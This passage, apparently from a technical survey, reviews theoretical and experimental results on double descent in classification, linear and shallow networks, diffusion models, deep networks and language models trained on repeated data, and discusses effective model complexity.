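When the data are separable, many weight vectors classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, the unit-length weight vector whose smallest margin on the training examples is largest.

The gradient scales each example's contribution by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. Once all margins are positive, the weights keep growing and this factor becomes close to e^(−m). An example whose margin is larger by 5 then contributes about 150 times less. As the weights grow, the differences between margins grow too, until only the examples closest to the boundary affect the direction of the weights.

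Training approaches its limit slowly. With a single example of length one, the weight b grows at a rate of about e^(−b), so b is roughly ln t and reaches only about 9 at t = 10,000. The exact curves describe the error in the limit, not after a realistic number of steps.

### Exact curves for two losses

Above the threshold, Deng and colleagues find the largest margin m for which some ρ satisfies

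average of (m − ρc − G)₊² = (1 − ρ²) p/n.

The left side measures how far the examples fall short of the margin m, and the right side measures how much of this shortfall the other directions of b can correct. The test error is then the probability that G exceeds ρc. Below the threshold, three coupled equations determine the error. Deng and colleagues prove that both results hold with probability one in the limit.

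Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, solved the same models for squared loss, treating the labels ±1 as numbers to fit. With γ = p/n, their formulas for the Gaussian clouds simplify to

test error = P(G > c²√((1 − γ)/(γ + c²))) for γ < 1,

test error = P(G > c²√((γ − 1)/(γ(γ + c²)))) for γ > 1.

At γ = 1 the error is ½ no matter how strong the signal is. The next table compares the losses when β has squared length 10 and there are three features per sample in total, each carrying an equal share of the signal. Deng and colleagues plot the same case for logistic loss. The data become separable at γ = 0.28.

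| γ = p/n | Test error, squared loss | Test error, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 24% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 31% | 8% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Squared loss produces a clear double descent with its peak at p = n. For logistic loss, Deng and colleagues report a U-shaped curve below γ = 0.28 and a second descent just above it, with a much lower peak than for squared loss. At p = n, where least squares is no better than guessing, the logistic error is already far into its second descent.

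Kini and Thrampoulidis find that in their plots, logistic loss always does better than squared loss when p exceeds n, and is less sensitive to model size. But if the learner can choose the best model size, squared loss sometimes does better, as in the logistic-label model when the first features carry most of the signal. They also note that least squares can classify every training example correctly before p reaches n. The peak is still at p = n, where the squared loss on the training set first reaches zero, rather than where the training misclassifications do.

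More data can increase the error with either loss. In one example with squared loss and a model that uses half of the d features, Kini and Thrampoulidis find a lower error with d/5 samples than with 3d/5.

### Correlated features and the limits of Gordon's method

Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, derived the exact margin and test error above the threshold for correlated Gaussian features. They allowed the probability of a label to be almost any continuous function of a linear combination of the features. Their simulations matched the theory well with only a few hundred samples and features.

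A second descent is not guaranteed in classification. With 800 independent features of equal variance, all visible to the learner, the error fell as the number of samples n grew, until the data were no longer separable. The error therefore rises with p/n throughout the separable range. Least squares has a second descent in the corresponding setting because its error must come down from an infinite peak, which the classification error does not have.

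Montanari and colleagues also studied Gaussian features with the same covariances as random nonlinear features. The error fell steadily as the width grew. At infinite width, the classifier is equivalent to a linear one that maximises a "soft" margin, which some examples may violate, so the nonlinearity again acts as regularisation. They conjectured that the random nonlinear features themselves give the same error. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) studies this question for random feature maps and non-Gaussian features.

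These proofs need a different method from those for regression. The ridge solution is an explicit formula in the data matrix, which random matrix theory can analyse, but the maximum-margin classifier is defined only as the solution of an optimisation problem. Both groups rewrite that problem as a minimum over weights b and a maximum over a second vector u, in which the Gaussian data matrix X appears in the product uᵀXb. They then use Gordon's comparison inequality to replace this product with a sum that contains only two random vectors. For convex problems, the optimal value stays almost the same, and the simpler problem reduces to one with a few unknown numbers.

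The method gives the error only at the end of training, so Deng and colleagues leave open whether classification has an epoch-wise double descent. In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2021) prove upper bounds on the error for finite samples with some wrong labels, but they do not derive error curves.

### Two-layer linear networks

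The simplest network with trained features has two layers of weights and no activation function. It can only represent linear functions, but its output depends on products of weights, so training is nonlinear. Olmin and Lindsten follow this network through training in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*.

They choose starting weights that keep the directions of the data independent. Each direction then has an effective weight z = ab, where a and b belong to different layers. Let s be the variance of the inputs along the direction, and k the covariance between input and output along it. If both layers learn at the same speed and start from equal weights,

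dz/dt = 2z(k − sz).

With one trained layer, the equation would be dz/dt = k − sz. Both networks converge to z = k/s, the single layer at rate s and the two-layer network at rate 2k. The two-layer network starts slowly because z multiplies the whole right-hand side of its equation.

For example, two directions might both have s = 1, with k = 1 in the first and k = 0.1 in the second. A single layer starting from zero reaches half of its final weight at t = 0.7 in both directions. A two-layer network starting from z = 0.001 reaches half at t = 3.5 in the first direction and t = 23 in the second. The two-layer network can therefore learn directions with equal input variance at very different times, which cannot happen in linear regression.

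As in linear regression, the test error is approximately a sum of curves with at most one minimum each. Olmin and Lindsten prove that this sum can descend twice only if at least one curve has an inflection point, where its curvature changes sign, between the earliest and latest minima. With two directions, this can happen in two ways. The error from the first direction may level off after overfitting while the second is still improving, or the second may still be in its slow start when the first begins to overfit. Only the first way is possible with a single trained layer.

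For a single layer that starts from zero, the condition is

ln(2/f₁) ≤ (s₁/s₂) ln(1/f₂),

where f is the fraction of the final weight that exceeds the true weight. If f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = 0.8, the first direction must have at least 6.2 times the variance of the second. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a second descent.

Simulations with ten weights showed second descents. When Olmin and Lindsten increased k for one weight and kept all input variances equal, double descent appeared only if both layers were trained.

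The results require the input–output covariance to have the same principal directions as the input covariance, and enough samples for the sample covariance to be close to the true one. They therefore provide little information about the region near p = n, and they don't give a model-wise curve.

### Features after one gradient step

Another way to keep the calculation manageable is to train the features for a single step, freeze them, and then fit the output layer by ridge regression. Ba and co-authors studied this procedure in 2022 for two-layer nonlinear networks. The step adds approximately one new direction to the first-layer weights, a "spike" aligned with the linear part of the target. If the step is large enough, the trained features can clearly outperform random features.

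Cui and co-authors later mapped the network after one large step to a random features model with such a spike, and derived its test error in the large-size limit from self-consistent equations that must be solved numerically. In principle, this gives the full error curve when only the output layer is refitted after the step, but not when the layers keep training together. Researchers in this area have mainly studied how much the step improves on fixed features, rather than whether the error descends twice.

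Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, obtain closed formulas for networks with any number of linear layers. In the limit of infinite width, one step of size η changes the matrix of inner products between training examples at layer ℓ from K to

K + (η²d_ℓ/n²) K y yᵀ K, where d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6.

The added term points towards the labels and is stronger in deeper layers, with d_ℓ equal to 1, 5, 14 and 30 in the first four layers. Ridge regression with the new features multiplies every prediction of the original ridge model by the same number, which is at least 1. This partly undoes the shrinkage from the ridge penalty but also amplifies noise.

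They calculate the bias, variance and test error when there are fewer samples than inputs. The step can improve on the best ridge model if the inputs vary strongly along one direction that helps predict the target, but not if the inputs have equal variance in every direction.

These formulas do not show a second descent because they apply only when there are fewer samples than inputs. Without a ridge penalty, the multiplier is exactly 1, so the step does not change the minimum-norm predictor. Any peak in that predictor's error would therefore remain after the step.

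### Shallow networks trained to the end

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, study two networks at the minimum of the training loss with weight decay. The first is a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input by its own product of two weights. The second is a quadratic network, whose neurons square their inputs. In both, a change of variables turns training into a convex problem. Training the diagonal network becomes linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and training the quadratic network amounts to estimating a matrix with a similar penalty on its eigenvalues.

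The effective number of samples is n for the diagonal network and n/d for the quadratic one, where d is the number of inputs. With noisy labels and weak weight decay, both networks show sample-wise double descent even though their features are trained. As the effective number of samples grows, the excess risk (noise excluded) falls, rises to a peak when that number is close to d, and then falls again. The height of the peak grows as λ^(−2/3), where λ is the strength of the weight decay, so a thousand times weaker decay gives a peak about a hundred times higher.

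For example, suppose a quadratic network has 1,000 inputs and the target's eigenvalues decay as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Up to constant factors, the rise begins near 20,000 samples and the peak is near a million. The network has at least as many neurons as inputs, and adding neurons does not move the peak, so there is no corresponding model-wise curve.

The results give the growth rates of the error, not its exact value. They come from equations that have been proved only when the effective number of samples is proportional to d and λ is fixed. Defilippis and colleagues apply the equations outside this range without a proof, but find close agreement with simulations. Their analysis does not follow the network during training.

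### Deep networks with a path penalty

Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, proves that the error of a multilayer nonlinear network can fall, rise and fall again as its width grows. The training loss includes a path penalty based on the products of the weights along every route from an input to the output. Yu's upper bound on the error is small at one moderate width and again at large widths, while the lower bound is much larger near the threshold. The ratio of the error at the peak to the error on either side goes to infinity as the number of samples grows.

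This result is stronger than the usual argument that an upper bound has two descents, because the lower bound applies to the error itself. But the theorem assumes that the penalty changes with the width according to a prescribed rule. Below the threshold, the rule requires a stronger penalty for wider networks, so the error rises because the fitted function shrinks further from the target, not because the network fits noise.

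Yu also proves that no single penalty for all widths can keep the guarantees below the threshold and still reach the low error of very wide networks. This does not show that the error of a network with a fixed penalty has a peak, since the error could be low even where the guarantee fails. Yu does not claim that the theorem explains double descent in networks without explicit regularisation. The bounds "match" only in a limited sense, because the upper bound is not the best possible for a fixed set of targets and a fixed input dimension. The bounds also do not determine the exact curve.

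*Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (Kim, Sun and Liang, 2026) proves that certain deep networks recover the correct features as the number of samples grows. The networks can have more parameters than samples but must have far fewer neurons than samples. The result concerns the limit of many samples, and does not derive an error curve or establish a second descent.

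### Diffusion models

Training a diffusion model is a regression problem in which the input is a noisy image and the target is the noise. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) ask in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* why large diffusion models can memorise their training images instead of overfitting harmlessly.

When each of n training images is paired with m fixed noise patterns, there are nm training pairs. For a random features model with p neurons trained on these pairs, formulas for the test loss show that it starts to rise when p is of order n, whatever the value of m. The loss peaks when p is of order nm, where the model can first fit all the pairs. It then falls again, but only to a plateau above its first minimum.

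The reason is that the nm pairs contain only n different images. With a single training image, the best denoiser on the training data always returns that image, however many noise patterns there are. More generally, the fitted model approaches the ideal denoiser for the training set rather than the one for all images, and so it reproduces training images. Past the peak, the variance falls but the bias keeps growing, whereas both fall in standard random features regression.

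The calculation behind the curves assumes Gaussian data in the proportional limit and relies on Gaussian equivalence, so it does not cover networks with trained features. Urfin and colleagues therefore also trained U-Nets, a standard type of denoising network, on between 512 and 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces. The networks had about 29,000 to 240 million parameters. The measured curves had the same overall shape, and the peak moved to larger models when either n or m increased. The exact proportionality to nm is a result for simple models.

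In practice each image appears with about a thousand or more noise patterns, so the peak lies at very large model sizes. Urfin and colleagues conclude that practical models are on the rising part of the curve before the peak. Large models can still be best with regularisation. A ridge penalty removed the peak and the plateau in the calculation, and early stopping removed them in the U-Net experiments.

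### Why the fixed-feature formulas stop working

The random-features solution of Bodin and Macris works because the feature matrix Z, and with it K = ZᵀZ/N, stays constant during training. If the first layer is also trained, both matrices change. The eigenvectors of K generally change too, so the directions no longer evolve separately and no single set of eigenvalues determines the error.

The trained features also depend on the labels. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance one. In a typical first gradient step from small weights, a neuron's weight vector moves roughly along the average of y_j x_j over the training examples. On training example i, this new direction gives the value

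(‖x_i‖²/n) y_i + (1/n) × sum over j ≠ i of y_j (x_j·x_i).

Since ‖x_i‖² is about d, the first term is about (d/n)y_i. It is as large as the label when d = n, and it has no counterpart on a new example. The trained feature therefore contains part of the training label, including its noise. Random matrix formulas for fixed features do not account for this, because they are derived for first-layer weights that are independent of the training examples. Studies of a single step often restore the independence by fitting the output layer to fresh samples, but ordinary training uses the same samples for both layers.

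Each solvable case avoids at least one of these difficulties. Olmin and Lindsten choose data and starting weights that keep the directions fixed. Bhandarkar and Hanin allow only one step, whose effect on K they can write down. Defilippis and colleagues find the minimum of the loss without following the path to it.

Dynamical mean-field theory can follow features that keep changing. But according to Bhandarkar and Hanin, it usually keeps the training set fixed while the width grows, and it describes the features only through self-consistent equations. Deriving a double descent curve over sample size would require the number of samples and the input dimension to grow too. Researchers have begun to do this for deep linear networks.

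## Deep-network experiments that have no derivation

No one has derived an exact error curve for a deep nonlinear network whose layers all train together. Apart from Yu's bounds, the evidence for double descent in such networks comes from experiments. The founding experiments are in *Deep Double Descent*.

### The 2019 experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues trained each type of network at many widths. They gave their ResNet-18s between 1 and the standard 64 channels in the first layer, and trained them for 4,000 epochs with Adam, a version of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained five-layer convolutional networks for 500,000 steps, mostly with ordinary SGD. They also trained six-layer Transformers to translate German into English and English into French.

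Most of the image experiments used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. In the runs with label noise, a mislabelled image kept the same wrong label throughout training.

In the best-known experiment, ResNet-18s of different widths were trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. As the width grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak where the training error first came close to zero, and fell again. For a sufficiently wide network, the test error also fell, rose and fell again over the 4,000 epochs of training. The table summarises the main results, including those for CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes instead of ten.

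| Data and network | Added label noise | Double descent over width | Double descent over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Adam | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Adam | 10% to 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 10% and 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | none | yes | not reported |
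| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Adam | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Adam | 10% and 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional, SGD | none | yes | no |
| Translation, Transformers, Adam | none | yes | no |

Test error could peak as width increased even with clean labels, but double descent over training time appeared only when label noise was added. With 20% label noise, it appeared for Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, and under three learning-rate schedules. During training, test error fell, rose and fell again in wide ResNets, followed a U-shaped curve in medium-sized ones that barely reached zero training error, and fell steadily in small ones. With 10% label noise, test error could be lower at the end of training than at its first minimum.

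Changes that made the training set harder to fit moved the peak in test error towards wider networks. More label noise, more training examples and data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images) all had this effect.

On clean CIFAR-10 images without augmentation, convolutional networks had a peak when trained with Adam but not with SGD. The choice of optimiser may explain this, but the runs also differed in length. The Adam runs lasted 4,000 epochs, while the SGD runs lasted 500,000 steps, or 1,280 epochs at a batch size of 128.

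Nakkiran and colleagues regard added label noise as a stand-in for any part of the target that the network can't represent, not as the underlying cause of double descent. If a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn decided which labels to change, the labels would contain no randomness. The network still couldn't distinguish the changes from noise, so the curve should look the same.

In the random features model, test error can peak even with clean labels, which supports the idea that the part of the target a model can't represent acts like label noise. But no one has calculated how large that part is for a trained deep network, so the theory doesn't explain why ResNets trained on clean labels showed a peak in test error on CIFAR-100 but only a plateau on CIFAR-10.

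Adding training examples moves the peak, so a network that was past the peak can end up at it. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation Transformers on 4,000 and on 18,000 examples. The larger training set generally gave a lower test loss, but at some widths it gave a higher one. The effect was milder in convolutional networks on noisy CIFAR-10, where, over a range of widths, four times as many images did not reduce the final test error.

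### Clean and mislabelled images inside the network

Later experiments tracked what changes inside a network during the second descent. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. Based on their layer sizes, the networks had about 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million weights. The seven-layer network trained for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million.

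Only the seven-layer network showed double descent. For the first 100 epochs it fitted the correctly labelled images but not the mislabelled ones. It then began to fit the mislabelled images, and the test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. By then it had fitted both groups well, and the test loss began to fall.

By the end of training, the three networks had fitted the wrong labels about equally well, so fitting them is not enough to cause a second descent. Kubo and colleagues consider the three outcomes consistent with those of the large, medium and small networks of 2019. The match is loose, because the small networks of 2019 never fitted their training data, while all three networks here did.

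Kubo and colleagues compared the network's average internal responses to correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same class across the layers, for example frogs labelled "frog" and frogs carrying another label. The responses diverged as the network learned the wrong labels, most strongly in the later layers. In the seven-layer network, correctly classified test images produced responses like those to the clean training images, while misclassified test images produced responses like those to the mislabelled ones.

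The five-layer network separated the two groups about as well as the seven-layer one but had no second descent. Separation may therefore be necessary for a second descent, but it isn't sufficient.

At about the time the second descent began, one of the 2,048 neurons in the second hidden layer of the deepest network became far more active than the rest. Its activity depended on what the image showed, not on the assigned label. Kubo and colleagues propose that this neuron helps compress the useful patterns into a small part of the network, which leaves the rest available to memorise wrong labels. The evidence is mainly the timing, and the smaller networks also developed such neurons, just before a million epochs, without a second descent. Removing the neuron during training would test the proposal more directly.

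In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated the quality of a network's features from the quality of its final layer. At different times during training, they fitted a new regularised linear classifier to the features and compared it with the network's own final layer. They also measured how many random directions they had to keep for the classes to remain separable. A smaller number indicates better features.

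In their example of epoch-wise double descent with label noise, the new classifier was more accurate on clean labels than the network itself, for both training and test images. The final layer was therefore using the features poorly. The features also got worse while test accuracy fell, as shown by a rise in the number of directions needed for separation. During the later recovery, the wrong labels influenced updates to the final layer more than the correct ones did. Without label noise, both the double descent and these changes disappeared.

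Chou and colleagues attribute this kind of double descent to an unusual training recipe, while Kubo and colleagues treat the second descent as a real gain in generalisation. The measurements are compatible, because a network that already fits the clean images will get most of its remaining updates from the mislabelled ones. The poor final layer is also consistent with Stephenson and Lee's experiment, which removed double descent by replacing that layer's weights during training.

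### Particle collisions

Experiments on particle-physics data suggest that added label noise isn't always necessary for epoch-wise double descent. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, Vigl and Heinrich (2025) trained small Transformers on 40,000 simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, to estimate each jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam. The widths ranged from 4 to 2,048, and training lasted up to 4,000 epochs. The test loss showed a second descent both as width increased and as training continued, but neither second descent went below the first minimum.

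They then trained three-layer networks to sort simulated collision events into four types, one of them a hypothetical process involving new particles. Large networks showed epoch-wise double descent when trained on 7 million events in the proportions of the full simulation, but not when trained on 800,000 events divided equally among the types.

Vigl and Heinrich suggest that the imbalance makes the network learn some features more slowly than others. This resembles the linear models in which useful directions that are learned slowly produce the second descent. But the two datasets also differ almost ninefold in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. Training on balanced and unbalanced sets of equal size would isolate it.

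### Averaging many networks at the peak

A peak can also depend on how the learner turns fitted networks into predictions. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared single networks trained by SGD with an approximate Bayesian average. A Bayesian learner averages predictions over all possible weights, favoring those that fit the data well and were plausible beforehand. To approximate this, they added random noise to each SGD step so the weights kept moving among plausible values. They did eight of these training runs for each width and saved predictions ten times per run.

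The experiments used five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. With 20% label noise, the test cross-entropy of the single networks (the average negative log probability assigned to the observed label) had a clear peak as width varied. The Bayesian average had no pronounced peak.

Cheng and Spiegel then made all the labels random. The best possible prediction is then 10% for every class, which gives a cross-entropy of 2.303. At width 14, where the curve peaked, single SGD networks had an average loss of 8.659, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.017% for the observed label. Their predictions were confidently wrong, while the Bayesian average matched the best possible loss to three decimal places.

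Averaging alone probably doesn't explain the size of that difference. If each of the 80 saved networks had memorised the random labels in its own way, their average would still have a loss of about 2.36. A loss of 2.303 suggests that each network's predictions were already close to uniform. The comparison would then be mainly between a method that memorises random labels and one that does not.

Cheng and Spiegel also prove an upper bound on the excess test loss. One of its four terms accounts for the extra loss from using a single fitted network instead of the Bayesian average. The random-label experiment suggests that this term plays a large role, because another term, which depends on how well the model class can describe the data, is zero when the labels are random. They did not estimate the remaining terms for these networks or show that the bound is tight, so the bound does not give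 the error curve.

Their layer sizes also show that the threshold can be far from what a simple parameter count predicts. At width 14, the network has about 76,000 parameters for 50,000 images. In the small digit networks of Belkin and colleagues, the threshold was roughly the number of images times the number of outputs, which here would be 500,000 parameters. The difference may be partly because Belkin and colleagues used squared loss, and fitting exact numbers takes more parameters than separating classes.

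Averaging ordinary SGD networks also lowers the peak. With 20% noise, averaging 32 networks removed the rise in classification error between widths 8 and 10. With random labels, averaging 16 shrank the peak in cross-entropy but did not remove it. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that a vote among five networks helped most near the threshold. The random features model behaves similarly, but no one has derived how much averaging lowers the peak for deep networks.

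### Language models and repeated text

Language models usually train on too much text to memorise all of it, but they can memorise passages that appear many times. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained Transformers on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a smaller set of repeated text.

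Moderate repetition did the most harm. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters had a test loss nearly as high as a model with 340 million. Repeating a larger set a few times did less harm, as did repeating a tiny set very often. The worst results occurred where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

When repeated text made up 90% of the tokens, the test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, the loss plateaued for a long time instead of rising. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising a moderately large set of repeated text uses up much of the model's capacity.

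Repeated data harmed copying more than it harmed test loss. With 3% repeated tokens, the worst repetition count reduced the effective model size by at most 15% as measured by test loss. On a task that required copying a paragraph, however, the model did only as well as one with a third as many parameters. Induction heads, the parts of the network that support such copying, also deteriorated.

All these models saw the same number of tokens, so the small ones trained for unusually long relative to their size. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead made the amount of text proportional to model size. They tested six models with 34 to 344 million parameters, again with 10% repeated tokens. The highest loss in each series was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. The number of repetitions that gave the highest loss fell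 from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest, almost in inverse proportion to size.

These small increases in loss can waste a lot of computation. With 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model at its worst repetition count did only as well as a model trained without repeated text on 67% as much computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues estimated the 67% from a curve fitted to six runs, so the exact figure is uncertain.

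They also derived the training and test losses for linear regression with duplicated samples, where the learner sees only some of the relevant inputs. Simulations of this model show a similar peak. The match is qualitative, and the horizontal axis is the number of repetitions instead of model size or training time.

Test loss in language models does not always show a clear second descent after its peak. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained 12-layer Transformers on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare, some as next-token predictors and others as text diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. After 50 epochs, test loss peaked at a width of about 400 for the next-token models and 600 for the diffusion models, but stayed high in wider models. Fraij and Dauncey suggest that the strong second descent seen in image classification may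 not apply to language. One small dataset and 50 epochs are limited evidence for this, especially since the translation Transformers of 2019 did show a second descent.

### How much the effect matters in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that double descent rarely appears in real applications. They say the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. They also expect ordinary regularisation, including early stopping and the effects of SGD, to remove the peak before the second descent. This may explain why well-known scaling studies of language models and vision Transformers generally don't show double descent.

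They object to explanations that fit one phenomenon and predict nothing else, but they do not want researchers to abandon the subject. As a deliberately absurd example, they show that the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters tracks test performance in one case of double descent. Better uses of double descent, in their view, include rethinking the bias-variance trade-off and developing methods such as the layer-specific step sizes of Heckel and Yilmaz.

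One objection is that curiosity is a good enough reason for research. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that most deep-learning researchers hope their work will eventually be useful. Another objection is that no one can know in advance which theories will be useful. They reply that researchers can predict this better than chance, and that funding decisions already rely on such predictions.

The 2019 experiments partly support the claim about regularisation. Nakkiran and colleagues report that double descent often disappears if training stops at the best moment, and that they never saw more data hurt performance when it did. Chou and colleagues add that the clearest forms of double descent usually come from deliberate choices such as adding label noise. But SGD alone does not prevent a peak, since many of the 2019 networks that showed one were trained with it. A convolutional network with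 weight decay also showed double descent.

Early stopping does not always remove the peak. When Nakkiran and colleagues chose the best stopping time for each ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-100 images, test error still peaked as width increased. Vigl and Heinrich found the same for 16-layer networks trained on 150,000 collision events, but not for three-layer networks trained on 3,000 events. In the larger experiment, a model with a billion parameters clearly outperformed the models below the threshold. Vigl and Heinrich chose the stopping times on the test set, which makes the early-stopped errors somewhat too low.

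In Urfin and colleagues' U-Nets, early stopping removed the peak in test loss, but the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, still showed double descent. They suspect that choosing the stopping time by this distance would remove that double descent too.

The absence of double descent from language-model scaling studies is limited evidence against it, because models that see far more text than they can memorise never approach the interpolation threshold, where a peak would be expected. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) studied training with limited text. Models trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens had a test loss that rose at 200 epochs and then fell. The researchers left most of these runs out of the fit because their scaling formula assumed that loss only falls with more epochs.

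*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a U-shaped curve over model size for a fixed amount of text, and double descent in a minority of runs. According to Chudnovsky and colleagues, developers have exhausted the high-quality public text used to train the largest models and must now repeat data. The case for ignoring double descent is therefore strongest for well-regularised models with plenty of fresh data, and weakens when data are scarce or repeated.

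### Observations without an exact theory

No exact theory yet covers the following observations. The last column gives the closest solved case and what it leaves out.

| Observation | Experiment | Closest exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels give ResNets a peak on CIFAR-100 but a plateau on CIFAR-10 | Nakkiran and colleagues | Random features can produce a peak without noise, but their features stay fixed |
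| On clean CIFAR-10, convolutional networks have a peak with Adam but not with SGD | Nakkiran and colleagues | The formulas for SGD cover least squares with fixed features, and not Adam |
| At some widths, Transformers do worse with 18,000 examples than with 4,000 | Nakkiran and colleagues | The sample-wise curve of least squares has no trained features |
| Some peaks over width survive the best early stopping | Nakkiran and colleagues; Vigl and Heinrich | Early stopping removes most of the damage at the threshold in equal-variance least squares |
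| The peak for 50,000 random labels is at about 76,000 parameters | Cheng and Spiegel | Cover's threshold applies to linear classifiers |
| Three networks fit the wrong labels, but only the deepest descends twice | Kubo and colleagues | Two-layer linear networks have no nonlinear features |
| Features get worse while test accuracy falls | Chou and colleagues | The full time course for random features keeps the features fixed |
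| Large networks descend twice in time on 7 million unbalanced events, but not on 800,000 balanced ones | Vigl and Heinrich | Linear models with several learning speeds do not include class balance |
| The most harmful number of repetitions falls almost in inverse proportion to model size | Chudnovsky and colleagues | Linear regression with duplicates reproduces the peak only qualitatively |
| Repeated text harms copying more than overall test loss | Hernandez and colleagues | The solved models have no counterpart to induction heads |
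| In U-Nets, the bias has its own peak, and the height of the error peak depends on the number of images | Urfin and colleagues | The random features solution for diffusion has neither property |

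## Whether the two descents have the same cause

Model-wise and epoch-wise double descent would have the same cause if one quantity grew with both model size and training time, and test error peaked at a particular value of that quantity. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed effective model complexity as this quantity, and their proposal can be tested in the models that have been solved exactly.

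### Effective model complexity

Let T be a complete training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training. Its effective model complexity is

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T's average training error on n samples is at most ε.

The average is over random training sets of size n, and ε is a small number, which Nakkiran and colleagues set to 0.1. The measure depends on the true labels and on the training procedure. Two older measures depend on neither: Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a family of models can fit random labels, and VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. They stay the same when noisy labels replace clean ones or when training lasts longer, so they can't explain why label noise moves the peak or why a curve over training time has one.

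The hypothesis concerns neural networks trained on n samples of natural data:

- If the EMC is well below n, any change to T that raises it lowers the test error.
- If the EMC is well above n, any such change again lowers the test error.
- If the EMC is close to n, such a change may lower or raise the test error.

Widening a network and training it for longer both raise its EMC. A wide network's EMC starts near zero and passes n during training, so its test error should fall, possibly rise as the training error approaches zero, and then fall again. A medium-sized network's EMC ends near n, so training can end while the test error is still rising, which gives a U-shaped curve. A small network's EMC never gets close to n, so its test error only falls. The ResNets in the 2019 experiments showed all three patterns.

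Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal. They have no principled way to choose ε and no definition of "well below" or "well above", and they do not fully understand what determines the width of the region in between. Allerbo and Schön add that the EMC is often impossible to calculate, especially for overparameterised models (*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, 2026). The hypothesis is also hard to refute because it permits a peak near n without requiring one.

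### Model size in the solved models

For model size, the proposal works well near the threshold. With p features, n > p samples and label noise of variance σ², unpenalised least squares has an average training error of σ²(1 − p/n). Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives an EMC of p/(1 − ε/σ²), which is 1.11p for σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1 and approaches p as ε shrinks. Under the hypothesis, the critical region is therefore near p = n, where tiny eigenvalues magnify the noise.

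Effective model complexity (EMC) also works better than a parameter count when labels are noiseless. A learner with every relevant feature can then fit any number of samples, so its EMC is infinite and never crosses the sample size n. This predicts no peak, which matches the exact curve.

A ridge penalty makes the data harder to fit, which lowers the EMC, so the peak should move to larger models. For features of equal variance, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives

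variance = (σ²/2) × [(1 + γ + λ)/√((1 + γ + λ)² − 4γ) − 1],

where γ = p/n. This is largest at γ = 1 + λ, so a penalty of 0.5 moves the variance peak from 1 to 1.5 features per sample, as the hypothesis suggests.

The agreement ends far above the threshold. In the earlier example with missing features, the excess risk rises from 4.33 at 3.5 features per sample to 4.64 at ten, although the EMC keeps growing. Stephenson and Lee point out this conflict with linear models and note that nobody has observed the corresponding rise in deep networks.

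### Two descents far below the threshold

The two-rate regression conflicts more seriously with the hypothesis. It has only 0.12 features per sample, so its EMC stays near or below 0.12n however long training lasts. The hypothesis therefore predicts that longer training will only lower the test error, but the excess risk rises from 1.33 to 1.49 before its second descent.

Heckel and Yilmaz conclude that epoch-wise double descent does not come from training time controlling model complexity. They found this double descent in both underparameterised and overparameterised models.

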